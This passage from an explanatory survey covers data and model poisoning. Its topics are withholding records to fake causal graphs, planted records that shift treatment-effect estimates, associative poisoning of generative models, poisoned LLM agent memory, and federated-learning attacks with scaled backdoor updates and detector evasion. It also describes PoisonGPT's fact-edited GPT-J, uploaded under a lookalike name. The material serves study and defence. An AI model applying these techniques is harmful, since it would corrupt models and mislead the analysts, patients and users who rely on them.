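so that the records passed on look like a sample from *q*. This is rejection sampling, a standard statistical method. In the example, each combination has a true probability of 1/4. The attacker wants 1/3 for the two that agree and 1/6 for the two that disagree. The ratios are 4/3 and 2/3, so the attacker keeps all of the first group and half of the second.

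For two balanced yes/no variables, an attacker who creates a correlation of ρ this way must withhold a share ρ/(1 + ρ) of the records, which is a quarter in the example. Erasing an existing correlation of ρ requires withholding a share ρ. The attacker can therefore hide a weak link by withholding only a few records, but must withhold 60 per cent of them to erase a correlation of 0.6.

### How well adversarial missingness works

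Koyuncu and colleagues mostly hide individual values instead of whole records, which makes the gaps look like ordinary missing data. Analysts who fill such gaps commonly assume that whether a value is missing depends only on values they can see. If older people skip a question about income and their age is on record, the analyst can adjust for age, but if people skip it because their income is high, the assumption fails. The attacker deliberately violates the assumption by choosing which values to hide based on what those values are.

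The attacker also wants to hide as few values as possible and to keep the false model close to the true distribution, in case an auditor compares it with independent data. To balance these aims, Koyuncu and colleagues trained a small neural network to select which values to hide. It simulates an analyst's algorithm on the incomplete data and adjusts which values it hides until the algorithm produces the false graph.

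The first experiment was an attempt to remove one link among three simulated variables. The trained network hid about 40 per cent of the values in the two linked columns. The link disappeared in every run and for every learning algorithm tested, including two based on PC, which the attack was not designed for. Hiding the same amount of data at random never removed the link.

The other test of this method used 853 real measurements of 11 variables from Sachs and colleagues, a common benchmark for causal discovery. The attack aimed to remove a link that the analyst's algorithm had correctly found in the complete data. Hiding 51 per cent of the values in three columns removed the link in 70 to 95 per cent of runs against MissDAG, an algorithm designed for incomplete data. Random gaps removed it in 15 to 50 per cent. An algorithm based on PC lost the link in every run with either the attack or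 random gaps, so its result can't be used to judge the attack. The graph learned from the complete data also differed by 12 links from the accepted graph, which has only 17.

Plain rejection sampling did less well. In a simulation with six variables, it left the values in both target columns missing in 70 per cent of rows. MissDAG then never found the link, but with some starting settings it also failed to find the link in every run with random gaps. A PC-based algorithm still found the link in 95 per cent of runs.

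All of these attacks leave gaps in the data that are conspicuous if someone looks in the right place. In the experiment with 11 variables, only 13.9 per cent of all values were missing, a total that might not worry an analyst. But the gaps were all in three columns and made up half of each, which a count by column would show.

Since signatures do not reveal missing records, a hospital could number its records before signing them, or publish its own totals for each combination of values. An auditor could then see how many records were missing, though not always why. Koyuncu and colleagues leave defences an open question. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes poisoning by deletion as understudied, because almost all research concerns inserted or substituted data.

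### Five records that cancel a treatment effect

An analyst may already know which variable is the cause and want to estimate how much difference it makes. In the simplest case, a randomised trial, the estimated effect is the difference between two averages. Suppose 100 treated people average 12 on a health measure and 100 controls average 10, so the estimated effect is 2. If an attacker adds five treated records with a value of −30, the treated average becomes (1,200 − 150)/105 = 10 and the estimated effect falls to zero.

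The five records are only 2.4 per cent of the data, but a simple check would find them if health cannot be negative. If the lowest permitted value is 0, the attacker needs 20 treated records at that value to get the same result.

Studies without randomisation give the attacker a better opportunity. Doctors may prescribe a drug mainly to sicker patients, so the analyst has to adjust for differences between the groups. One common method, augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW), uses two models. The first estimates the probability *e* that a person with certain characteristics receives the treatment. The other predicts that person's outcome with treatment, μ<sub>1</sub>, and without it, μ<sub>0</sub>. For a treated person with outcome *Y*, the method calculates

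$$\varphi = \mu_1 - \mu_0 + \frac{Y - \mu_1}{e}$$

and it uses a matching formula for untreated people. The estimated effect is the average of φ over all records. Dividing by *e* gives more weight to treated people of a type that is rarely treated, because they stand in for many similar people who went untreated.

An attacker can exploit this weight without adding an implausible value. Suppose 999 records give an estimated effect of 2, and the attacker adds a treated patient with an outcome of 8, whose predicted outcome is 12 with treatment and 10 without. If half of such patients get the treatment, φ is 2 − 4/0.5 = −6, and the new record lowers the estimate by 0.008. If only 2 per cent do, φ is 2 − 4/0.02 = −198, and the same outcome lowers the estimate by 0.2. Eleven such records would cancel the effect if the analyst did not refit the two models.

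AIPW is doubly robust, meaning that with enough unpoisoned data it gives the right answer if either of its models is correct. This protects against a badly specified model, but not against an attacker who chooses which records go into the data.

### Auditing an estimate before anyone attacks it

Kim (2026), in *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation*, proposes a way to calculate how easily an attacker could move an AIPW estimate. The audit does not look for poison in the existing data. It works out how far a given number of added records could push the result, and how few would change the decision that depends on it:

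1. List possible records that would pass the study's normal checks.
2. Set limits on how many could come from one patient profile, one contributor, one hospital and the whole network.
3. Calculate how far each record would push the estimate in the direction of interest.
4. Go through the list from the largest push to the smallest, accepting each record that does not break a limit.

Kim proves that the first *k* accepted records are the worst possible set of *k*, as long as the analyst does not refit the two models. The proof relies on nested limits, where each contributor belongs to one hospital and each hospital to one network. Under these limits, if a set leaves out the most harmful record, the attacker can always put it in place of a less harmful one without breaking a limit. The proof fails if, for example, one contributor supplies several hospitals, because accepting the most harmful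 record might then use up a place that two slightly less harmful ones could have shared.

In practice, analysts refit their models when new data arrives, which may reduce the attack's effect. In a small example, two added records made the estimate negative when the models were kept fixed, but it took four when Kim refitted them. Kim therefore derives a second score for each record that also includes its approximate effect through the refitted models. In tests with one added record, this score reduced the prediction error by 30 per cent.

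The main simulations used 1,500 records and a true effect of 0.5. Kim added 15 chosen records, refitted both models and measured how far the estimate fell. The result depended heavily on overlap, which is the extent to which treated and untreated people have similar characteristics:

| Models used by the analyst | Good overlap | Moderate overlap | Poor overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.113 | 0.413 | 1.761 |
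| Outcome model wrong | 0.168 | 0.578 | 2.477 |
| Treatment model wrong | 0.097 | 0.256 | 0.736 |
| Both correct, random records added | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.001 |

With moderate overlap and two correct models, adding poisoned records equal to 1 per cent of the data removed most of the estimated effect. With poor overlap, it made a benefit look like a harm. Adding random records made no difference, so a test with random errors would have missed this weakness.

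Kim also audited a real study of 1,566 people, in which giving up smoking was associated with an estimated weight gain of 3.40 kg over ten years. Adding sixteen records could lower this estimate by 1.34 kg or raise it by 1.48 kg, each about three times the standard error. Adding 5 per cent more records lowered it to 0.04 kg. The usual standard error measures uncertainty from random sampling, so it does not reflect this sensitivity.

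### Limits on weights and on sources

The most direct defence is to cap the weights. In the earlier example, a cap of 5 means that the patient of a rarely treated type lowers the estimate by 0.02 instead of 0.2. In Kim's simulations with poor overlap and 2 per cent poison, a cap of 3 reduced the typical error under attack from 1.37 to 0.23. It also slightly reduced the error without an attack, but both models were correct in this test, and a cap can bias the estimate if the outcome model is wrong. In the smoking study, a cap of 5 hardly changed the original estimate, but 16 records could still move it by more than 1.1 kg.

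Limiting how many records each source may add helps much less once the models are refitted. With 5 per cent poison, strict limits on contributors and hospitals reduced the largest possible shift by 60 per cent when the models were fixed, but by only 9 per cent after refitting. The limits would still force an attacker to corrupt more hospitals, since the largest share of the poison from any one hospital fell from 37 to 12.5 per cent.

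A rule against duplicate records is not enough to prevent the attack either. With moderate overlap and 5 per cent poison, adding different records moved the estimate by 0.507, compared with 0.247 for copies of the single worst record. The refitted models can fit many copies of one patient more easily than many different unusual patients.

Kim also proves an upper limit on the shift after refitting, provided that the analyst caps the weights and uses sufficiently stable models. None of the 750 simulated attacks exceeded this limit, but it was typically at least 10,000 times the actual shift, which makes it too loose to show that a real study is safe. The approximate score is more useful in practice, although it comes with no guarantee.

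The audit will also underestimate the risk if the analyst's list of possible records leaves out a type that a real attacker could submit. It does not cover attackers who delete or replace records, so it would miss adversarial missingness. It also assumes that the analyst has adjusted for the right variables, and the analyst has to justify that assumption separately through ordinary causal analysis.

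### Changing which features appear together

*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* is about association, a looser relation than causation. The attacker changes how often two features occur together in a generative model's output. For two yes/no features, the attack adds ε to the share of training examples with both features and to the share with neither, and subtracts ε from each of the two shares with only one feature. The overall frequency of each feature stays the same.

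If the four shares each start at 1/4, setting ε = 1/12 changes them to 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. These are the same shares as in the example of withheld records, so the correlation is again 0.33. An attacker who replaces records needs to change only a sixth of them, rather than withhold a quarter, and keeps the dataset at its original size.

Most of the experiments replaced as many images as possible. For the features "high cheekbones" and "male" in the celebrity photographs, the attack replaced 58 per cent of the training set. The correlation between the two features rose from −0.14 to 0.44 in images from a generative adversarial network, but only from −0.06 to 0.16 in images from a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The paper found no significant change in how often each feature appeared, and a standard measure of image quality stayed about the same.

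An attacker who controls a small part of the data achieves much less. In a separate test on the adversarial network, the attacker's share of the data was varied in steps of 5 percentage points. The correlation grew steadily with that share, but the difference from clean models was statistically significant only above 10 per cent. The honest images pull the correlation back towards its true value because the two features appear throughout them, whereas a backdoor trigger does not occur in clean data.

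By the paper's own formula, the computation needed to detect the attack by checking all pairs of features grows with the square of the number of features, not exponentially as the paper states. The paper considers this check infeasible, but 40 labelled features give only 780 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly. The main difficulty is knowing the correct correlations, since the defender may have no clean data to compare with. An attacker can also choose a feature that nobody has labelled.

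Researchers sometimes use synthetic records in place of private medical data. If a poisoned generator produces those records, an analyst who runs the PC algorithm on them may find a link that does not exist in real patients.

### False associations in an agent's memory

An attacker could also plant a false causal claim in the external memory where many AI agents store notes on past tasks for later retrieval. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) cites AgentPoison, an attack that inserts crafted entries into this memory to make the agent misbehave in a chosen way. Inserting a false causal claim in the same way would not change the model's weights, so it is not model poisoning in the sense used here. Deleting the false entry would remove the claim at its source, whereas a model that has learned a false causal relation usually needs retraining.

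Memory makes an agent more likely to rely on misleading correlations, even without an attack. In tests on household tasks, adding a memory system called A-Mem to the language model Qwen3.6-27B raised its accuracy from 52 to 76 per cent. But on tasks designed to contain a misleading correlation produced by an unrecorded common cause, the share of reasoning that relied on the correlation rose from 7 to 62 per cent. Such memory systems retrieve notes that resemble the current task without checking whether the relationships in them are causal.

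A false entry can also reinforce itself, because the agent acts on it and then stores a record of the action. The paper's defence, CAMEL, adjusts how the memory represents each entry when the agent stores it and again on retrieval. CAMEL reduced reliance on misleading correlations without retraining the model, and the paper reports that it also withstood attacks designed to defeat it.

### Accurate predictions and wrong advice

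Accuracy monitoring is a poor way to detect causal poisoning. Suppose that in the trial with five planted records, individual outcomes within each group typically vary by 10 points around the average. A model that predicts 12 for treated people and 10 for controls has a typical error of 10 on unpoisoned data. The poisoned model predicts 10 for everyone, and its typical error on the same data is 10.1. That 1 per cent difference could easily be chance, yet the estimated treatment effect has fallen from 2 points to zero.

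A wrong graph can be even harder to detect this way. If an attack destroys a collider, the algorithm may reverse an arrow elsewhere in the graph. A model in which A causes B can fit the data exactly as well as one in which B causes A. The two models would then predict B from A equally well, but changing A would alter B only if the first were true.

Poisoning is easier to detect by inspecting a finished causal model than by inspecting a neural network. A causal graph may have only a dozen arrows, and each is a claim that an expert can dispute. An effect estimate is a single number, which researchers can compare with earlier studies or test in a randomised trial. Causal poisoning is therefore most dangerous where there is little prior knowledge and nobody can run an experiment, which is also where people most need to infer causes from existing data.

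There is little research on these attacks. In 2023, Koyuncu and colleagues cited only two earlier papers on poisoning causal discovery, both by Alsuwat and colleagues. Members of that group also wrote much of the later work on defence, including *Data poisoning attacks detection* (Alsuwat, 2023), which combines the PC algorithm with federated learning. Kim lists a handful of earlier papers on attacks against estimated effects and related quantities, on subjects such as treatment assignment in randomised trials and the estimated value of decision policies.

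All the attacks on graphs and effects described here took place in simulations or on stored datasets, and no experiment involved an organisation acting on the result. Kim's theory also covers only fairly simple statistical models, and does not yet extend to the flexible machine-learning methods that analysts can use instead.

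## Poisoned updates in federated learning

Most of the attacks described so far reach a model through its training data. In federated learning, a participant can change the model directly. Many devices or organisations train one shared model without handing over their data. According to Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, Google uses this method to predict the next word on its Gboard keyboard, Apple uses it for speech recognition in Siri, and WeBank uses it to predict credit risk. Training proceeds in rounds:

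1. The server sends the current model to some or all of the participants.
2. Each participant trains the model on its own data.
3. Each participant sends back its update, which is the difference between the trained model and the one it received.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model.

The server never sees the participants' data, so it cannot check whether an update came from honest training. A malicious participant can skip training and send any numbers as its update. Everyone else's data stays clean, and there is no shared dataset to tamper with.

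### One update against nine

Suppose ten participants update a model with a single parameter. Nine send 1 and the tenth, an attacker, sends −9. The average is (9 − 9)/10 = 0, so the attacker's update cancels the other nine and the parameter doesn't move. A more extreme number would move the average further, but the median of the ten updates is 1 whatever the attacker sends.

An attacker who can only alter training data has less freedom, because the desired update has to come from training on that data. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its slope with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no choice of data can produce a slope of −9, but an attacker who edits the update directly can write in that value.

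Some federated systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only the total of all the updates. This protects privacy, because a single update can reveal something about the data used to compute it. But in this example the server would receive a total of 0, the same as if all ten participants had sent 0, so it could not find the −9 or calculate the median.

### Three ways to limit one participant's influence

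If the server sees individual updates, it can replace the average with a rule that tolerates some false ones, such as the median or the trimmed mean. Both treat each parameter separately. The trimmed mean is the average of the values left after the server discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest.

Krum compares whole updates. If there are *m* updates and at most *c* are malicious, the server adds up the squared distances from each update to its *m* − *c* − 2 nearest neighbours and uses only the update with the smallest total. With ten updates and one attacker, each update is compared with seven neighbours. If the nine honest updates are all 1 and the malicious one is −9, each honest update has a total of 0 and the malicious one has a total of 700, so Krum picks a 1.

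All three rules stop the attack here because the honest participants send identical updates. Real participants have different data and so send different updates, which makes a poisoned update harder to distinguish from an honest one.

### Lowering accuracy despite robust averaging

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, designed attacks on these rules. (Byzantine participants are ones that may fail or misbehave in any way.) In each round, the attacker estimates whether honest training would raise or lower each parameter and pushes it the other way. Against the median and trimmed mean, the malicious participants send values just beyond the most extreme honest value.

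Suppose eight honest participants send −2, −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two attackers both send −2.5:

| Rule | Honest updates only | With the two attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0.3 |
| Median | 1 | 0.5 |
| Trimmed mean (two dropped from each end) | 1 | 0.17 |

The trimmed mean discards both malicious values, but the attack still lowers the result. Because the rule drops the attackers' two values as the lowest, it keeps the honest −2 and −1, while still dropping the honest 3 and 4. Sending −1,000 instead of −2.5 would not move the median or the trimmed mean any further, but it would drastically lower the ordinary average.

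The attacker gets a malicious update past Krum by sending several nearly identical ones, so that each has close neighbours. With 100 participants, 20 of them malicious, Krum compares each update with its 78 nearest neighbours. For a malicious update, 19 of those can be the attacker's own, so it has to be reasonably close to only 59 honest ones. The attacker starts with a large change and halves it until Krum would select the resulting update.

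Fang and colleagues tested the attacks with 100 participants, of which the attacker controlled 20 in every round. In the version below, the attacker knew only the data and models on those 20 devices, plus the server's averaging rule. The figures are error rates of neural networks on handwritten digits and on tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer:

| Rule | Digits, no attack | Digits, attacked | Tissue, no attack | Tissue, attacked |
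|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 75% | 29% | 73% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 14% | 17% | 69% |
| Median | 6% | 28% | 17% | 57% |

When the same 20 devices followed the training procedure but used digits with flipped labels, the error was only 10 per cent with Krum, 7 per cent with the trimmed mean and 16 per cent with the median. Controlling the updates directly therefore made the attack far stronger against Krum, but added only 12 percentage points of error with the median and 7 with the trimmed mean.

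An operator might not notice the attack. Fang and colleagues found that the training error kept falling until the model converged, as it would without an attack, so there was no sudden jump to set off an alarm. The final model is worse than it could have been, but the operator may have nothing to compare it with.

The paper also adapts two defences against poisoned data, RONI and TRIM, to discard suspicious updates instead of suspicious examples. The server needs a small trusted dataset, in this case 100 images, and drops the updates that most increase the model's error or loss on those images. For a simpler digit classifier trained with the trimmed mean, the loss-based version reduced the error under attack from 23 to 12 per cent, the same as without an attack. With Krum, it reduced the error only from 72 to 58 per cent. The error-based version sometimes increased the error because it discarded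 updates from honest clients.

### A backdoor from one participant in one round

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, used false updates to plant backdoors. If a participant simply trains on poisoned data and submits the result, averaging dilutes it and the model soon forgets the backdoor. They got round this by scaling up the update. Let *G* be the current model, *n* the number of participants in the whole system, *m* the number in this round, *L<sub>i</sub>* participant *i*'s trained model, and η a setting that controls the size of each step. The server computes

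$$G_{\text{new}} = G + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(L_i - G)$$

The attacker has trained a backdoored model *X* and wants *G*<sub>new</sub> to equal it. Late in training, the honest updates roughly cancel out, so the attacker can ignore them and submit

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{n}{\eta}(X - G) + G$$

In both main experiments, *n*/η was 100. If a parameter is 3 in the current model and 3.2 in the backdoored one, the attacker sends an update of 20 instead of 0.2. The server divides it by 100, and the parameter becomes 3.2. An attacker who doesn't know the right factor can raise the factor each round and check how well the backdoor works.

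The first experiment used CIFAR-10, divided among 100 participants, with ten chosen at random in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain cars, such as green cars or cars with racing stripes, as birds. These triggers occur naturally, so nobody has to alter an image to activate the backdoor. The second experiment trained a word predictor on posts by 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 users participating in each round. The attacker picked the beginning of a sentence, such as "pasta from Astoria is", and the word the model should suggest next.

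One malicious participant in a single round immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100 per cent without affecting accuracy on the main task. As honest participants continued to train the model, the backdoor faded at a rate that depended on the trigger. Even a weak word-prediction backdoor stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors planted early in training disappeared quickly, but those planted when the model was close to its final state tended to last.

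An attacker with several participants can renew the backdoor whenever the server selects one of them. On CIFAR-10, controlling the updates of 1 per cent of participants worked as well as poisoning only the data of 20 per cent. For word prediction, controlling eight participants out of about 80,000, or 0.01 per cent, gave an average success rate of 50 per cent. Matching this by poisoning data alone would take far more participants, though Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the number as 400 in their introduction and as 2.5 per cent, or about 2,000, in their results.

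A server without secure aggregation could look for unusually large updates. The attacker can try to avoid detection by training the backdoored model to minimise a combined loss, α*L*<sub>class</sub> + (1 − α)*L*<sub>ano</sub>. *L*<sub>class</sub> measures mistakes on ordinary and triggered inputs, and *L*<sub>ano</sub> measures how abnormal the model looks to the server's detector. Honest updates vary a lot because people's data does, so a somewhat unusual malicious update may go undetected.

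Krum can even make this attack easier. Late in training, honest updates scatter widely around the current model, and the attacker can submit a backdoored model close to the centre, which Krum is likely to pick. Because Krum doesn't average the updates, the attacker doesn't need to scale up the malicious one.

### What robust averaging costs honest participants

A robust rule cannot distinguish an attacker's update from an honest update based on unusual data. Suppose three of ten phone owners write in a dialect, and their phones send an update of 1 for a parameter that helps to predict the dialect's words. The other seven phones send 0. The average is 0.3, so the model learns a little of the dialect. The median is 0 and Krum also selects a 0, so under either rule the model learns none of it. A trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest values gives 0.17.

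Shejwalkar and colleagues measured this cost without any attack, using CIFAR-10 images spread unevenly over 1,000 participants:

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum (averages several updates chosen by Krum) | 86.2% |
| Median | 84.2% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

Krum does badly because it learns from only one participant in each round. The trimmed mean did not reduce accuracy in this comparison, but it did in Fang and colleagues' experiments. There, the error rate on tissue images was 9 per cent with plain averaging, 17 per cent with the trimmed mean or the median, and 29 per cent with Krum. They trimmed 20 values from each end out of 100, discarding 40 per cent of the honest information when there was no attack, which may explain part of the difference. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor, the median reduced accuracy from 19.3 to 16.2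 per cent.

Norm bounding takes less computation. The server shrinks any update whose overall size exceeds a limit. With a limit of 2, the −9 in the first example becomes −2 and the average is 0.7. Updates from honest participants with unusual data still count, and accuracy in the CIFAR-10 comparison was again 86.6 per cent. The attacker's update also still counts, but a single huge value can no longer outweigh all the others.

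### How many participants an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that real attackers control far fewer participants than these experiments assume. Gboard has about a billion installations, so controlling a quarter of them would take 250 million phones. To change the updates, the attacker also has to break into each phone's software, avoid detection, and keep up with changes to the app. The researchers therefore consider 0.01 per cent of participants a realistic upper limit for attackers who alter updates, and 0.1 per cent for those who only alter data. Even 0.01 per cent of Gboard's installations would be 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at their estimate of about $25 for a cheap phone.

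With so few attackers, most rounds include none. If the server picks 50 participants and 0.01 per cent of all participants are malicious, about one round in 200 contains an attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks designed to lower accuracy and found that robust rules, including norm bounding, kept the loss below one percentage point at these shares. In most settings, the loss was still below one point when the attacker controlled 1 per cent of participants.

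The paper's evidence for plain averaging is weaker. It calls plain averaging highly robust, but its introduction reports that 0.01 per cent of participants reduced accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4 to 73.4 per cent. A later section puts the loss on the same dataset at about 2 points. Elsewhere, the paper says that a fall from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82 would be significant for a commercial service and hard to detect. The result also depends on how many participants are selected in each round. Real systems may select up to 5,000, according to the paper, and at that size about 39 per cent of rounds would include an attacker. One update of unlimited size can ruin an average, so the case for norm bounding is much stronger than the case for no defence.

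Shejwalkar and colleagues consider false updates unlikely in federations of up to 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their systems. They base this on a judgement about incentives and security, not on experiments. An attacker who got into one hospital in a federation of ten would control 10 per cent of the participants.

Shejwalkar and colleagues do not test backdoors, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only 0.01 per cent of participants to backdoor their word predictor, which is within the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues call realistic. Norm bounding would restrict the scaling that this attack relies on, but an attacker with more participants can make up for it. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues limited the size of updates and added noise, the backdoor still worked if the attacker controlled at least 5 per cent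 of the participants in a round. Stricter limits stopped it but also made the model worse at its main task.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested six backdoor attacks under conditions they consider practical. The server chose ten of 100 participants at random, participants differed in their data and computing power, and some lost their connection. The researchers averaged each attack's success rate over the final tenth of training instead of using the rate after the last round. Several attacks succeeded almost everywhere under idealised conditions, but results under the practical ones depended heavily on the dataset. Several attacks still did well on CIFAR-10, film reviews and news articles, but most were weak or erratic on tables of hospital and shopping records. One attack worked on the shopping data only at a share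 of attackers where the model's normal accuracy also collapsed, which an operator would notice.

These results suggest that earlier tests overstated how reliable the attacks are, but two of the study's choices complicate the comparison. The study lets attackers control 1 to 10 per cent of participants, which is 100 to 1,000 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for altered updates. It also forbids scaling up updates, on the grounds that scaling visibly damages the model. Scaling is the main step of model replacement, so that attack's poor results on the shopping data are weak evidence about the original version.

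Other recent work is also divided. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic than sending ordinary-sized backdoored updates over many rounds, and notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade. *XFED* (2026) makes the attacker's task easier with an attack on robust rules that does not require the malicious participants to collude. Operators have adopted few of the published defences. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list, only three offer a robust averaging rule.

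### Altered model files

An attacker's update in federated learning is averaged with other participants' updates, but someone who uploads a finished model to a public repository chooses every weight in it. In 2023, the company Mithril Security demonstrated this with GPT-J-6B, an open language model, in an experiment it called PoisonGPT. It used a published technique for editing a single fact by adjusting a small part of the weights, and made the model claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. It then uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under a name one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that developed the original. The model still answered other questions normally, and its accuracy on a standard benchmark hardly changed.

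A digital signature can prevent some attacks of this type. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and anyone who downloads it can check the signature with a matching public key. If the check passes, the holder of the secret key signed this file and nobody has changed it since. The check would fail if a hacker had replaced the weights on the server. An attacker could still sign a poisoned model with their own key, upload it under a similar name, and fool users who don't know which key to expect. A signature also doesn't show that the model was clean when the publisher signed it, so the contractor who planted the street-sign backdoor could have supplied a valid one.

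A provenance record lists a model's origins, such as its training data, its code and any earlier model it builds on. If investigators find a poisoned dataset or base model, they can use these records to trace which other models are affected. But a signature on a record only proves who made the statements in it. Checking those statements by repeating the training takes a lot of computation, and even an honest rerun usually produces different weights because of randomness in training. For a federated model, a complete record would have to cover every participant's updates, which secure aggregation is designed to hide.

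### The same failures through a different entrance

Altered weights cause the same failures as altered data. The updates in Fang and colleagues' experiments made the model less accurate overall, as flipped labels can. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' model failed only on inputs with a trigger, as the street-sign classifier did. PoisonGPT was a targeted attack, because it gave a false answer to a particular question without a trigger. False updates can also mislead a causal analysis. If the ten numbers in the first example were hospitals' estimates of a drug's benefit, a single false report of −9 would make a useful drug appear to have no benefit.

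This overlap is expected, because poisoned data also does its damage by changing the weights. Weight poisoning is therefore a different point of entry, not a fifth kind of failure, but it requires different defences. Relabelling examples, searching for outliers or removing suspicious images does nothing against a false update or an edited file, because the training data may be clean. The defender has to limit the updates, control who can publish the file, or test the finished model.

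## The kinds of poisoning compared under the same conditions

The success rates given so far come from different datasets, models and poisoning rates, so they do not show which attack is strongest. Feature collision, for example, succeeded every time in one of the experiments above and 1.25 per cent of the time in another. A fair comparison changes only the attack. Few studies do this, and none seems to cover all four kinds of poisoning.

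### Label flips and backdoors on the same images

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared random label flips with backdoors on two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Each set has ten classes, and they used 8,000 images from each for training and 2,000 for testing. They trained three classifiers: logistic regression (which turns weighted sums of the pixels into class probabilities), a linear SVM, and a random forest (in which 100 decision trees vote on the class).

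Both attacks changed 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the training images. To flip labels, Khan and Abusaqer gave each selected image a random wrong label. To plant a backdoor, they added a white square of 3 by 3 pixels to the bottom right corner and changed the label to class 0. At 20 per cent, the results were:

| Images | Model | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, labels flipped | Accuracy, backdoor | Backdoor success rate |
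|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |
| Digits | Linear SVM | 84.0% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 99.6% |
| Digits | Random forest | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 100% |
| Clothing | Logistic regression | 83.0% | 78.0% | 82.0% | 98.7% |
| Clothing | Linear SVM | 76.7% | 70.7% | 73.4% | 99.4% |
| Clothing | Random forest | 84.6% | 84.4% | 84.5% | 100% |

The backdoor worked about as well at the lower rates. With 5 per cent of the images poisoned, its success rate was at least 96.7 per cent and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points. But 5 per cent is still 400 images, and the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 worked with about 75, so the study does not show how few poisoned images a backdoor needs.

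Label flipping clearly damaged the two linear models, but the random forest lost less than one point at every rate. The flips were spread over nine wrong classes, so at a 20 per cent flip rate each wrong label appeared on only about 2 per cent of the images in a class, while 80 per cent kept the right one. Combining the trees' votes helps to average out such scattered errors. Logistic regression had 7,850 parameters to fit to 8,000 images, so it may have fitted individual flips.

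Voting did not protect the random forest from the backdoor. Each tree normally trains on a random sample containing about 63 per cent of the training images, so even at the lowest poisoning rate every tree's sample would have included about 250 images with the white square, all labelled as class 0.

These results do not show which of the two kinds of attack is worse in general. Random flips do far less damage to SVMs than the chosen flips described earlier, and the two attacks have different aims. Each result also comes from a single random seed, so some of the small differences are probably noise. For instance, the linear SVM lost 6.6 points on the clothing images with 10 per cent of the labels flipped, but 6.0 points with 20 per cent flipped.

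*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also compares label flips with backdoors, using pretrained models that classify a table row by comparing it with labelled example rows. The attacker corrupts only those example rows, so this is not model poisoning in the sense used here, and neither is poisoning an agent's memory.

### Published attacks under common rules

For feature poisoning and backdoors with correct labels, the main comparison is the 2021 benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues. They first repeated four attacks on CIFAR-10 in roughly their original settings, and then changed one condition at a time. The attacks were feature collision, the convex polytope, an early version of the label-consistent backdoor, and a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in the training images. Most success rates below are averages over 100 trials with random targets:

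| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Label-consistent backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard optimiser, images cropped and flipped at random | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 4% | 88% (no change) | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 steps out of 255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
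| Network pretrained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Network unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% (no change) | 2% |

Most of these changes bring the test closer to normal practice. With random cropping and flipping, for example, the network rarely trains on the exact image the attacker calculated. (For the convex polytope attack under this condition, the paper's main text gives 19 per cent, but its appendix gives 12.) Stricter pixel limits leave the attacker less room to change an image's features. But each attack had different weaknesses, and the convex polytope attack even improved when the network came from a different dataset.

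The 1 per cent for the label-consistent backdoor is a slightly unfair measure of the attack, because the test put the trigger in only one corner, while the later version puts it in all four.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested six attacks under the same rules on CIFAR-10. The attacker could poison 1 per cent of the training images and change each pixel by at most 8 steps. In one test, the victim retrained only the last layer of a network, using 2,500 images. In the other, the victim trained a network from scratch on 50,000 images.

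| Attack | Last layer retrained, network known | Last layer retrained, network unknown | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

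The bullseye polytope was clearly the best attack when the attacker knew the network, but only gradient matching had much success against networks trained from scratch. Gradient matching's success rate ranged from 45 per cent on ResNet-18 to 8 per cent on VGG11, an older design. Its developers had reported 90 per cent on ResNet-18, but with pixel changes twice as large. Many of the other differences between attacks are too small to rank them. The paper's appendix gives lower figures than its main text for four attacks, including 2 per cent instead of 10 for the hidden-trigger backdoor when the attacker knew the network.

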